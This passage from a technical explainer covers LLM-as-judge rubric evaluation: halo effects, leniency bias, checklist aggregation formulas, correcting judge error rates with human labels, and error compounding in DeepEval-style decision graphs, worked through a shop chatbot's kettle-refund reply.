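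The three strongest judges made mostly different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%. So the errors are still related, but far less than in the decision-model comparison. That study looked at confident errors, many on items where people disagreed, whereas Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous items.

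### One item per call or the whole list

If the evaluator puts all five kettle items into one call, the judge reads the policy and the reply only once, but the items may affect each other. A warm apology can give the judge a good impression of the whole reply, and the judge may then pass the refund time without much checking. Psychologists have known about this halo effect in human ratings since 1920. RocketEval found that earlier answers can also sway later ones.

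Sunkavalli measured the halo effect in essay grading by estimating the score each essay should get on each criterion, given its overall quality and the judge's strictness, and subtracting that from the actual score. If the differences are positively correlated across criteria, one impression has probably coloured all the scores. The median correlation among six cheaper judges was 0.31 when the judge scored all five criteria in one call, and 0.16 when it scored each in a separate call. Separate calls can't remove the effect completely, probably because the judge still reads the whole essay every time. Trained human raters showed at least as strong a halo effect as the judges on the same essays and criteria.

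Less halo doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. Pan and colleagues tested this directly on a sample from RubricEval, again reporting balanced accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole list, with explanations | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One item per call, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One item per call, with explanation | 77.4 | 82.2 |

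Separate calls look clearly better on this benchmark, whose design favours them. It contains only items that caused disagreement when models answered whole lists, and the labels for the easy set are verdicts that models gave one item at a time. GPT-4.1 was one of those models, so it was partly reproducing its own answers on the easy items. On the hard items, with explanations, the advantage of separate calls shrinks to about five points for Qwen and four for GPT-4.1.

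*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* avoids this problem because its labels come from people, and it shows no general advantage for separate calls. Across all nine data sets, the three LLM judges were 0.3 to 1.5 points more accurate when they read the whole list. Most of the gain for Luna and Gemini came from one set of essays, and without it no judge showed a significant difference. Luna still gave a different answer on 24% of items when it switched from separate calls to whole lists, compared with about 14% when it repeated the same whole-list calls on a sample.

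The length of the text probably explains much of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues found that putting several items into one call had small and mixed effects when judges assessed research reports. When they assessed coding records, all six judges tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points. Each item in a coding record may require the judge to search tens of thousands of tokens for different evidence. A shop whose chatbot writes short replies can reasonably start with one call per reply and compare its verdicts with those from separate calls on a labelled sample.

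Separate calls also cost less than their number suggests. The decision-model study had about five items per text, yet separate calls cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole list in one call. Providers often charge less for prompt text they have just processed, and part of the bill is for what the judge writes.

### The lean towards "yes"

An unsure judge still has to choose an answer, and it may choose the same one too often. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark quiz answers as "correct" or "incorrect", given the right answers. They described each judge with two numbers. With probability C, the judge gives the right verdict. Otherwise it says "correct" with probability L, its leniency. A judge that favours neither verdict would have an L of 0.5. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts is then (1 − C) · L, shown in the last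 column.

| Judge | C | L | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that small models lean towards "correct" more strongly than large ones, but their figures don't quite support this. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are equally lenient when unsure, the most lenient judge is a large model, and the small JudgeLM leans towards "incorrect". Llama 3.1 8B does accept about twice as many wrong answers as the 70B version, because it is unsure more often.

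In 2025, Jain and colleagues found an even stronger bias toward accepting in much better models. Their judges typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback on students' programs but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback, 83.8%. If the shop's judge had rates of 96% and 25%, it would pass 75% of the replies with a wrong refund time. A real improvement of ten points in the chatbot would then appear as about two, because the reported difference is the real difference multiplied by 0.96 − 0.75, or 0.21.

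*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that models tended to answer "no" when researchers rephrased classification tasks as survey-style questions in English. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B all gave more "no" answers, including more wrong ones, to yes/no questions than to the neutral version. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". On graded scales, recent judges are often harsh. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored essays below the human reference.

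So judges in the work of 2025 and 2026 show no general lean towards "yes", although they can lean that way very strongly on particular tasks. The direction may depend on the task. A judge has to find a mistake to reject feedback on a program, and if it finds none, it says the feedback is valid. But when an item asks whether a text mentions something, a judge that finds nothing says "no". If this is right, an evaluator should worry most about items that a response passes unless the judge spots a fault, such as "Does the reply avoid false promises?"

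The prompt can also change how readily a judge says yes. Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence before saying yes. On a sample of coding records, this raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered the stronger Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An evaluator therefore has to test a stricter prompt on labelled examples with the judge that will use it. If p is available, the evaluator can also correct a judge's lean by moving the cut-off.

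### Narrow questions and easy questions

A narrow question limits what the judge has to decide, but the judge may still have to read and interpret a lot. One RuVerBench question is whether a coding assistant avoids revealing its hidden instructions. A user asks for a secret key, and the assistant refuses but quotes the hidden rule that forbids sharing it. The judge wrongly answered yes, based on the refusal. To answer correctly, it had to identify the hidden instructions and recognise one of them in an otherwise correct refusal.

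Whether a small judge can replace a large one therefore depends on the kind of item. On RuVerBench's research reports, Qwen3.5 9B scored 90.6 on items about dates and numbers, three points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. On items about reasoning and conditions, it scored 83.9, almost 12 points behind. On items about how a model had used its tools in the coding records, it was 16 points behind. The question "Does the reply say that the refund takes ten working days?" is similar to the items about dates and numbers. The evidence is in one sentence of a short reply, so a good small model should usually answer it correctly.

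## Adding up a checklist

The evaluator's program combines the judge's verdicts on the kettle reply into a grade. This takes no further calls to the judge, so the shop can try several formulas on the same stored verdicts. The formula determines how much a failed item lowers the grade and how much a wrong verdict distorts it.

### Shares, weights and strict rules

The simplest score is the share of items that receive a yes. A weighted score adds up the weights of those items and divides by the total weight of all items. Under an all-must-pass rule, the score is 1 if every verdict is yes and 0 otherwise. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for models that search for financial information, reports all three scores for the same 701 items.

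An evaluator can also take the minimum verdict or the harmonic mean, n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ), which low values pull down sharply. With yes/no verdicts, both match all-must-pass, because a single 0 makes the whole score 0. They differ from it only when the judge returns grades or probabilities.

Suppose the manager gives 35 points to the refund amount, 30 to the refund time, 15 to the kettle instructions, and 10 each to acknowledging the damage and to politeness. The last column of the table uses the less certain judge from the previous section, which gave probabilities of 0.99 for the refund amount and 0.60 for the refund time. Its other probabilities are 0.05 for the kettle instructions, 0.98 for acknowledging the damage and 0.97 for politeness.

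| Formula | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share passed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Weighted sum | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| All must pass | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The wrong verdict on refund time adds 20 points to the share passed and 30 to the weighted sum. Weights therefore make errors on important items more expensive, and the manager should check the judge most carefully on those items. All-must-pass gives the right result here, but only because the reply also fails on the kettle instructions. (For probabilities, the table multiplies them together, which treats the items as independent.)

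Strict rules also reject many good replies. If a judge recognises each passed item 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect reply gets a yes on every item with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, for a five-item checklist and 35% for a ten-item one.

On a benchmark, the evaluator also has to combine scores across requests. Malaquias Junior and colleagues pool all verdicts in *Prosa*, so a request with 20 items counts four times as much as one with five. In *FinFIRST*, experts divide 100 points among the items of each question, so every question counts equally toward the weighted score.

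Some rubrics include items with negative weights for mistakes to avoid. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats "yes" on such an item as avoiding the mistake and drops the minus sign from its weight, so that more yes verdicts always mean a better response. The paper also uses probabilities in the weighted sum, which reduced the small model Qwen3-1.7B's average distance from GPT-4o's scores from 0.471 to 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 1, still a very large error.

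### A formula with adjustable strictness

A hospital may want one bad statement to sink a response, while the operator of a casual chatbot may not mind. Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, lets the evaluator choose the strictness with a power mean:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The result approaches the lowest verdict as p falls and the highest as p rises. For verdicts of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.77 at p = −10, 0.87 at p = 1 and 0.93 at p = 10.

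In Meshkov's method, the judge grades each statement in a response on five levels worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The evaluator sets a "temperature" T between 0.1 and 1, which is unrelated to a language model's randomness setting. The program computes p = −8 + 22.5(T − 0.1) and combines the grades using a power mean with exponent p. If p is negative, it first replaces zeros with one billionth, because a negative power of zero is undefined. It then multiplies the mean by (1 − z)^(1.5 − T), where z is the share of statements graded 0.

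The kettle reply shows a problem with this design. With four verdicts of 1 and one of 0, the score is practically zero at T = 0.45, 0.64 at T = 0.5 and 0.88 at T = 1. Nearly all the change from strict to moderate scoring happens between T = 0.45 and T = 0.5. Even at T = 0.5, which Meshkov describes as balanced, the penalty for the zero verdict lowers the score from the ordinary average of 0.80 to 0.64.

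Meshkov tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini as judge on three sets of 172 to 198 texts that people had graded, and compared it with DeepEval and with RAGAS, a software library that averages yes/no verdicts. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human grades.

| Method | Summaries: faithfulness | Summaries: relevance | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean, best temperature | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
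| RAGAS | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.171 |
| DeepEval | 0.395 | 0.315 | −0.052 |

The method did better than DeepEval on all three sets. Against RAGAS, only its advantage on relevance is statistically significant, and that advantage is inflated because Meshkov picked the best of five temperatures on the same texts. The power mean contributes almost nothing: replacing it with an ordinary average, while keeping the penalty, lowered the correlations by 0.004, 0 and 0.008. Merging the five levels into yes and no lowered the correlation on relevance by 0.244, so the gain there came from the graded verdicts.

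A rank correlation is also a poor test of strictness, because a stricter formula can lower every score without changing the order much. A hospital would want to know how many dangerous responses pass at a given setting, and none of the three data sets measures that.

### Weights from human labels

If nobody knows how much each item should count, a model can estimate it. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) holds the items and verdicts fixed and compares scores weighted by a model's 1-to-5 importance ratings with two alternatives: the weighting for correlated items that Shen and colleagues proposed, and a tree that combines related items before the final sum. Neither alternative consistently improved the results.

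The weights Sun and colleagues used made a large difference, but they were learned from thousands of human preferences, so they contained information that the verdicts lacked. Combining the same verdicts in another way, without human labels, makes much less difference.

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains a small neural network to predict human ratings. GPT-3.5 was asked nine questions about conversations between users and a technical help system. Eight concerned qualities such as naturalness and citations, and one asked how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The network receives the probability GPT-3.5 gives to every permitted answer to all nine questions. Three layers of weights turn these into predicted probabilities for a person's answers, and the score is the average satisfaction rating, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

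Each layer of the network has shared weights plus adjustments for each human rater, since one rater may give a 3 where another would give a 4. The network first learns to predict all nine human answers, and training then concentrates on satisfaction. Hashemi and colleagues used 741 sets of ratings by 24 people on 250 artificial conversations, and tested the network on 223 real conversations.

| Method | Typical error | Correlation with human ratings |
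|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answer on satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network with the satisfaction question only | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network with all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| The same, without adjustments for each rater | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Network that also receives the rater's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Always predicting the average rating would give an error of 0.82, which is lower than the error of GPT-3.5's direct answer. The eight narrower questions clearly helped, because the network with only the satisfaction question had the same training and did worse. But most of the improvement disappears without the adjustments for each rater, and a shop can't make those adjustments for customers it has never met.

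The last row shows that better verdicts would help more than a better formula. When the network was given the person's answers to the other eight questions, the correlation doubled. GPT-3.5's answers on redundancy had a correlation of only 0.03 with human answers, and leaving that question out made no significant difference. RocketEval, which uses a small model as judge, also learns a weight for each item.

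### How wrong verdicts shift the average

Even the plain average changes a judge's errors in a predictable way. Let s be the true share of items that a chatbot's replies pass. The judge says yes to a share t of the items that truly pass and to a share f of those that truly fail. The expected score is then

t · s + f · (1 − s) = f + (t − f)s.

The pass-rate formula from the first section also applies to a whole checklist. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a chatbot with a true share of 0.8 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78, and one with a true share of 0.6 gets 0.66. The better chatbot stays ahead, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. A longer checklist doesn't restore the gap, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of items.

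*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same error rates to show that the direction of the error depends on the true score. The reported share is correct when the true share is f / (1 − t + f), which is 0.75 here. Chatbots with a true share below 0.75 score too high, and those above it score too low.

Expected scores are guaranteed to rank the two chatbots correctly only if t is greater than f and both rates are the same for each chatbot. Suppose the worse chatbot writes so confidently that the judge accepts 70% of its failed items instead of 30%. Its expected score rises from 0.66 to 0.82, and it overtakes the better one. Any acceptance rate above 60% for its failed items would be enough to reverse the ranking.

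The rates can also differ when the judge has no preference for either chatbot, because the chatbots may fail different items. If one usually gets the refund time wrong and the other is often rude, a judge that misses wrong refund times but notices rudeness will have a higher f for the first chatbot. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the rates for each item separately.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge reversed the ranking of two real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but Mistral Large, as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge's t − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from wrong ones.

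### Why ten items may be worth three

Random errors are a different problem, and averaging does reduce them. Let v be the variance of the error in one verdict, and let r be the correlation between the errors in any two verdicts. The sum of n errors has variance nv + n(n − 1)rv, because each error contributes v and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

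(v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and ten items cut the variance to a tenth. If r is 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times that, so the ten items are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. A hundred items would be equivalent to about 3.3, and no list could exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3. Shen and colleagues' bound on wrong picks has the same limit, but here it comes from the judge's errors.

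Most measurements of r compare different models on the same question. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to about two independent judges. Adding more judges of this kind could never make it equivalent to more than about 2.6. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised the correlation to 0.456. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other data sets the best judge beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

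*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model was 90.5% accurate. A vote among 15 models was only 84.3% accurate, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Stronger models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

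These figures limit what an evaluator gains from adding judges, but they don't give r for a checklist, which is the correlation between one judge's errors on different items about the same reply. The nearest evidence is the halo effect in essay grading. If r equalled the median correlations that Sunkavalli found, ten items would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones with the whole list in one call and 4.1 with separate calls. But the measure depends heavily on how the baseline is set. For the same human raters, it ranged from 0 to 0.26 with one baseline and from 0.36 to 0.59 with another.

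In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item lists. Zhu built the answers so that the correct verdict on every item was known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge accepted 10.4% of missing elements but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Its errors clustered within answers and questions. Five of the 130 different items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five might help more than lengthening every list.

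### Good rankings from a weak judge

A weak judge can rank chatbots well and still misjudge single replies, because a chatbot's overall score averages many replies. Suppose one reply passes four of five items, another passes three, and the judge has t = 0.9, f = 0.3 and r = 0.3. The expected gap between their scores is 0.12, but the judge's errors give each score a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. By a rough calculation that splits ties evenly, the better reply wins only about 64% of the time. Ties are common because five equally weighted items allow only six different scores.

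If the judge scores 100 such replies from each chatbot, and its errors on different replies are independent, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.033. The gap of 0.12 is then 3.6 standard deviations, so the better chatbot almost always gets the higher score. Errors that the judge repeats on every reply don't average out and are included in t and f. If t and f are the same for both chatbots, these errors shrink the gap without reversing it.

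*Prosa* shows how stable such rankings can be. On the items that Malaquias Junior and colleagues kept after filtering, all three judges gave the same verdict in only 83.8% of cases, yet they ranked the 16 models identically. When the judges gave overall scores instead, the two that differed most agreed on only seven ranks. Some of this stability comes from removing items after seeing the results, but the unfiltered list already produced agreement on 14 ranks. The study did not compare the judges with human graders, and their rankings would be just as similar if all three made the same mistake.

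In Zhu's data, the judge was wrong on only 4.7% of its verdicts, and its total scores had a correlation of 0.921 with the correct totals. But with a pass mark of six out of ten, it got one in ten pass-or-fail decisions wrong. Many answers were close to the mark, where a single wrong verdict can change the decision. RocketEval's results also look better for rankings than for single cases.

### Correcting the score with human labels

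If the evaluator knows t and f, a simple rearrangement recovers the true share from the reported share p:

s = (p − f) / (t − f).

For the reported 0.78, this gives 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. The evaluator estimates t and f by having people answer a sample of the items and comparing their answers with the judge's verdicts.

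Suppose the shop's staff label 200 verdicts, half where the correct answer is yes and half where it is no. Each chatbot's corrected score then has a 95% interval of about ±8 points under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of replies. The gap between the chatbots is more precise, about 20 ± 4 points, because an error in the estimated rates moves both scores together. The labels should come from many replies, since a judge's errors on one reply tend to be related.

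Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated its error rates from 10% of the labelled pairs. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

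With that much uncertainty, the shop might do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. For the chatbot with a true share of 0.6, 200 human labels on randomly chosen items alone give an interval of about ±7 points. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on true yes and true no cases has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the corrected score can be more precise than the labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

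A weak judge therefore saves labelling work mainly when the shop can reuse the estimated rates. The correction still works if next month's chatbot passes more items, as long as t and f stay the same. They did not stay the same in Fiedler's biology test. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in that test, where the true lead was 4.8 points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
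|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with the same rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same rates for both models made the error much worse, because the formula divides by t − f, which enlarges any mismatch. Using separate rates avoided a confident wrong answer but gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model and adjusts their average using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers, giving an inaccurate judge less weight. Its estimate put the right model ahead but overstated the lead about threefold.

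Fiedler recommends measuring t − f separately for each system before sharing any labels between them, and making weaker claims if the values are low or differ. The shop would therefore need to label some replies from every new chatbot, at least until the rates prove stable. The correction also applies only to averages. If 60% of items truly pass, 18% of the example judge's yes verdicts are wrong, and the correction doesn't show which ones.

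## Decision graphs and the effect of one wrong node

On a checklist, the judge answers every item, and a wrong verdict shifts the score by that item's weight. In a decision graph, a verdict also determines which question the judge answers next, so a single error can move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

### How a graph runs

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines. In a directed graph, the lines are arrows that a program can follow only one way. The graph is acyclic if no route along the arrows returns to a node it has left. A program working through a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, therefore always finishes, and it can always run each node after the nodes it depends on.

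A decision tree is a DAG in which every node except the first (the root) has exactly one incoming arrow. In other DAGs, several paths can lead to the same node, so the evaluator writes a shared question only once.

A graph for the shop could start with "Did the item arrive damaged?" If the verdict is yes, the judge checks whether the reply says the customer can throw the item away. If it is no, the judge checks whether the reply explains how to send the item back. The judge gets only the follow-up question that applies, so it doesn't need a "not applicable" answer, which judges rarely choose.

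DeepEval's DAG metric builds such graphs from four kinds of node.

| Node | What happens there | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A model extracts or rewrites material without scoring it | Copy out every sentence about the refund |
| Binary judgement | A model answers yes or no | Do these sentences promise a full refund? |
| Non-binary judgement | A model picks one of several named outcomes | Is the refund time right, wrong or missing? |
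| Verdict | The program assigns a score or hands over to another metric | Wrong time: 2 points out of 10 |

In the current version, the evaluator attaches the verdict endings directly to the judgement nodes instead of creating separate nodes for them. According to DeepEval's *DAG (Deep Acyclic Graph)*, the reference page for the metric, only the ending reached sets the score. An ending either has a value from 0 to 10, which the program divides by ten, or points to another metric, whose score the program uses. That metric can be G-Eval, DeepEval's tool for holistic scoring, so an evaluator can check hard rules first and then use one overall judgement for a matter of taste.

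The software checks the graph before running it and rejects loops and any binary node that doesn't have exactly one "yes" branch and one "no" branch. That check would have caught a mistake in the 2025 post in which Ip announced the metric. The sample code there has two "no" branches and no "yes" branch, so the graph has no next step when the judge answers "yes".

### A meeting summary, scored twice

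DeepEval's *Building a DAG Metric* uses a short meeting transcript as its main example. Alice, Bob and Charlie agree to fix a product by Friday, start preparing the marketing on Monday and meet again on Wednesday. A model has summarised the meeting under the headings "Intro", "Body" and "Conclusion", and the metric checks the format of the summary:

1. A task node extracts all the headings.
2. A binary node checks whether the list contains all three required headings. If not, the score is 0.
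3. If it does, a non-binary node classifies their order. The correct order earns 10 points, two headings out of order earn 4, and all three out of order earn 2.

When every node is right, the first node returns "Intro, Body, Conclusion", the second returns yes, and the third finds that the order is correct. The summary gets 10 points, or 1.0 after the division, which is above the default pass mark of 0.5.

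Now suppose the task node misses the last heading and returns only "Intro, Body". In the sample code, the second node's prompt contains this list but not the summary, so the judge correctly answers "no" based on the input it receives. The third node never runs, and a perfectly formatted summary scores 0 instead of the top score because the task node missed one word.

An error at the third node lowers the score less. If the judge extracts and checks the headings correctly but wrongly decides that two are out of order, the summary gets 0.4.

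### How errors compound

Let a be the probability that the judge is right at any one node. The first node is right with probability a. If errors are independent, the second is also right with probability a, so both are right with probability a · a. Each further node multiplies the result by a again, and the judge gets a whole path of d nodes right with probability

aᵈ.

| Accuracy at each node | 1 node | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 8 nodes |
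|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

This hurts weak judges more than strong ones. A judge that is right 80% of the time trails one that is right 95% of the time by 15 points on a single node and by 35 points on a three-node path. Splitting the task helps only if the narrow questions are much easier than the broad one. If a weak judge can put a summary into the right score category 70% of the time in a single call, it needs to be right about 89% of the time at each of three nodes to do equally well.

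### Why the root matters most

The formula treats all nodes alike, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But it only measures whether the whole path is right, not how wrong the score is. An error near the root usually lowers the score more, since it can rule out every high-scoring outcome. It can also affect more responses, since all of them pass through the root and only some reach each later node.

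If errors are rare, the average loss per response is roughly the sum of r · e · c over all nodes, where r is the share of responses that reach a node, e is the judge's error rate there, and c is the average number of points lost when the judge picks the wrong branch.

In the meeting example, suppose the judge is right 90% of the time at every node and the summary deserves 10 points. An error at either of the first two nodes gives 0, and an error at the third gives 4. The average score is then 0.729 × 10 + 0.081 × 4, or about 7.6. Making one of the first two nodes perfect would raise it to about 8.5, compared with 8.1 for the third.

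DeepEval also has a customer-support example that fits the kettle reply. The root node checks whether the response promises a refund outside the stated policy. If it does, the score is 0. Otherwise, a second node rates the response as "Helpful and clear" (10 points), "Helpful but unclear" (6) or "Dismissive" (2).

Suppose the shop treats promising a refund in three days instead of ten as outside the policy. The kettle reply should then get 0. If the judge misses the wrong refund time, as it did on the checklist, the reply could easily get 10 for its friendly tone and clear promise. On the checklist, the same mistake raised the score from 60% to 80%.

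The sample code makes this mistake quite likely because it gives the root node the response but not the policy. The evaluator has to add the policy to the prompt or state the ten days in the question.

### Wrong turns that do no harm

A wrong verdict doesn't always lead to a wrong result. If the judge in the meeting example returns "all out of order" instead of "two out of order", the score drops from 0.4 to 0.2, but the summary fails either way. Two errors can also cancel out. If the task node omits a heading, the judge may mistakenly find that all three are present, which puts the evaluation back on the correct path.

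In *SemTree*, Gao, Ding and Sun (2026) used a tree to decide whether a written rule applies to someone's situation. They found two nodes where every possible answer led to the same decision, so a wrong answer there could not change the result. The judge answered one of these two questions in 1,786 of 8,276 test cases. Removing the nodes would save those calls.

A second test by Gao and colleagues allows a comparison of aᵈ with a real tree. The tree sorted 3,079 messages from bank customers into 77 kinds of request. The correct category for a message also determines the correct answer to each question on the path to it. The judge answered 6.21% of the questions wrongly, and the average path had 7.69 questions. The formula predicts that 0.9379^7.69, or 61%, of the paths would be entirely right, but the tree put 82.0% of the messages into the right category. After repairs to the questions, the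 cut-offs and the judge, the error rate was 3.44% over an average of 7.42 questions. The formula then predicts 77%, and the measured accuracy was 86.2%.

One likely reason for the difference is that errors cluster on difficult messages. If a judge is right 100% of the time on half the messages and 80% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is 90%, but it gets 75.6% of three-node paths entirely right, compared with the 72.9% the formula gives for a uniform 90%. Another reason is that some wrong turns still end in the right category. Unlike a hand-drawn graph, the tree was also built by software from the judge's actual answers, so a mistake the judge makes regularly can still lead to the right category. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

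For a hand-drawn graph, then, aᵈ is better treated as a warning than as a prediction. But wrong answers along the path still caused nearly all the failures. Of the original tree's 553 wrong decisions, 542 had at least one wrong answer on the path.

### Making the path more accurate

The simplest remedy is to give the judge less work. In the meeting example, a few lines of code could find the three headings, check that none is missing and compare their order. A model is only useful if the evaluator wants to accept variations such as "Opening remarks". Ip's *LLM-as-a-Judge in 2026* includes a node that uses a model to check whether a response has four sentences or fewer, which code would also do better. DeepEval's task and judgement nodes all call a model, so the evaluator would have to run these checks in code before the graph starts.

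The table compares several remedies on a three-node path where the judge is right 80% of the time at each node. It assumes that the code never fails and that repeated votes are independent.

| Change | Model calls | Whole path right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 51% |
| Three votes at the root | 5 | 57% |
| A judge with 95% accuracy at the root | 3 | 61% |
| Three votes at every node | 9 | 72% |
| Code for the first two nodes | 1 | 80% |

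A stronger judge improves the chance of a correct path equally at any node, but the root is usually the best place for it because errors there do more damage. DeepEval uses one LLM judge for the whole graph, although a verdict can lead to a second metric that can have its own judge. Its "hybrid" mode runs the task nodes with the LLM and the judgement nodes with Jev, the decision model from the earlier comparison of single verdicts. Binary nodes then use a fixed cut-off, counting any probability of at least 0.5 as yes.

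That rule treats close calls the same as confident answers. Gao and colleagues had Jev check Chinese shop listings against a ban on products that promise to make people taller, with an exemption for claims about children. One listing advertised a "height-growth artifact" without mentioning children, but Jev gave the exemption a probability of 0.51, so the listing was allowed, as it would have been at 0.99. In the bank-message test, choosing the cut-off that gave the best results for the whole tree, instead of for each question separately, raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.8%.

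Repeated votes only remove errors that vary from run to run, so they won't help if the judge accepts three working days every time. Yagubyan estimated that matching the majority of 50 votes with 95% probability takes 11 votes on average, and 15 for the least stable questions. Clear yes/no items should need fewer votes than the closely matched pairs used for that estimate.

An evaluator can also make a node less sensitive to one bad verdict. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests websites built by models and skips a test if a feature it depends on has failed. Each feature has about three separate checks. Compared with running every test, scores fell by an average of 6.0 points when a single failed check blocked every test below it, and by 0.6 points when a feature only had to pass half its checks.

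Part of that loss came from real but minor faults, but the strict rule is also vulnerable to the evaluator's own errors. The evaluator passed 95.7% of the checks that people had passed. If its errors are independent, it would wrongly block a sound feature with three checks about 12% of the time under the strict rule and 0.5% of the time under the looser one.

Skipping tests also saves money. Based on the token totals Wang and colleagues report, the graph used 18% to 26% fewer tokens than running every test. They summarize the saving as 23% to 26%, but only two of the four models fall in that range.

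### What a later node can read

A node's prompt can contain only the original response, or it can include results from earlier nodes. DeepEval recommends connecting two nodes only when the second needs the first's output. In the meeting example, both judgement nodes receive the extracted headings. The evaluator can also give any node the original summary, which would let the second node detect a heading missing from the extracted list.

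CheckLLM's *DAG Metric*, a similar tool, lets the evaluator insert the previous node's score and written reasoning into the next prompt. By default, the final score is a weighted average of the scores of all the nodes visited, so one wrong verdict changes it less than in DeepEval unless the verdict also changes the route. If the path reaches a node that the evaluator has marked as final, that node alone sets the score.

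Seeing earlier results can help a judge a lot when the steps depend on each other. In *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), GPT-4o graded the individual steps of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), either alone or with the outputs of the earlier steps that fed into them. People had marked 195 steps in 150 task records as failures. The judge found 67% of these without the earlier outputs and 89% with them, while its false alarm rate fell from 15% to 7%. The gain was 15 points in tasks of up to three steps and 28 points in tasks of six or more.

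A request to look up order 4171 may look fine on its own, but it is clearly wrong if the previous step found that the customer's order number is 4117.

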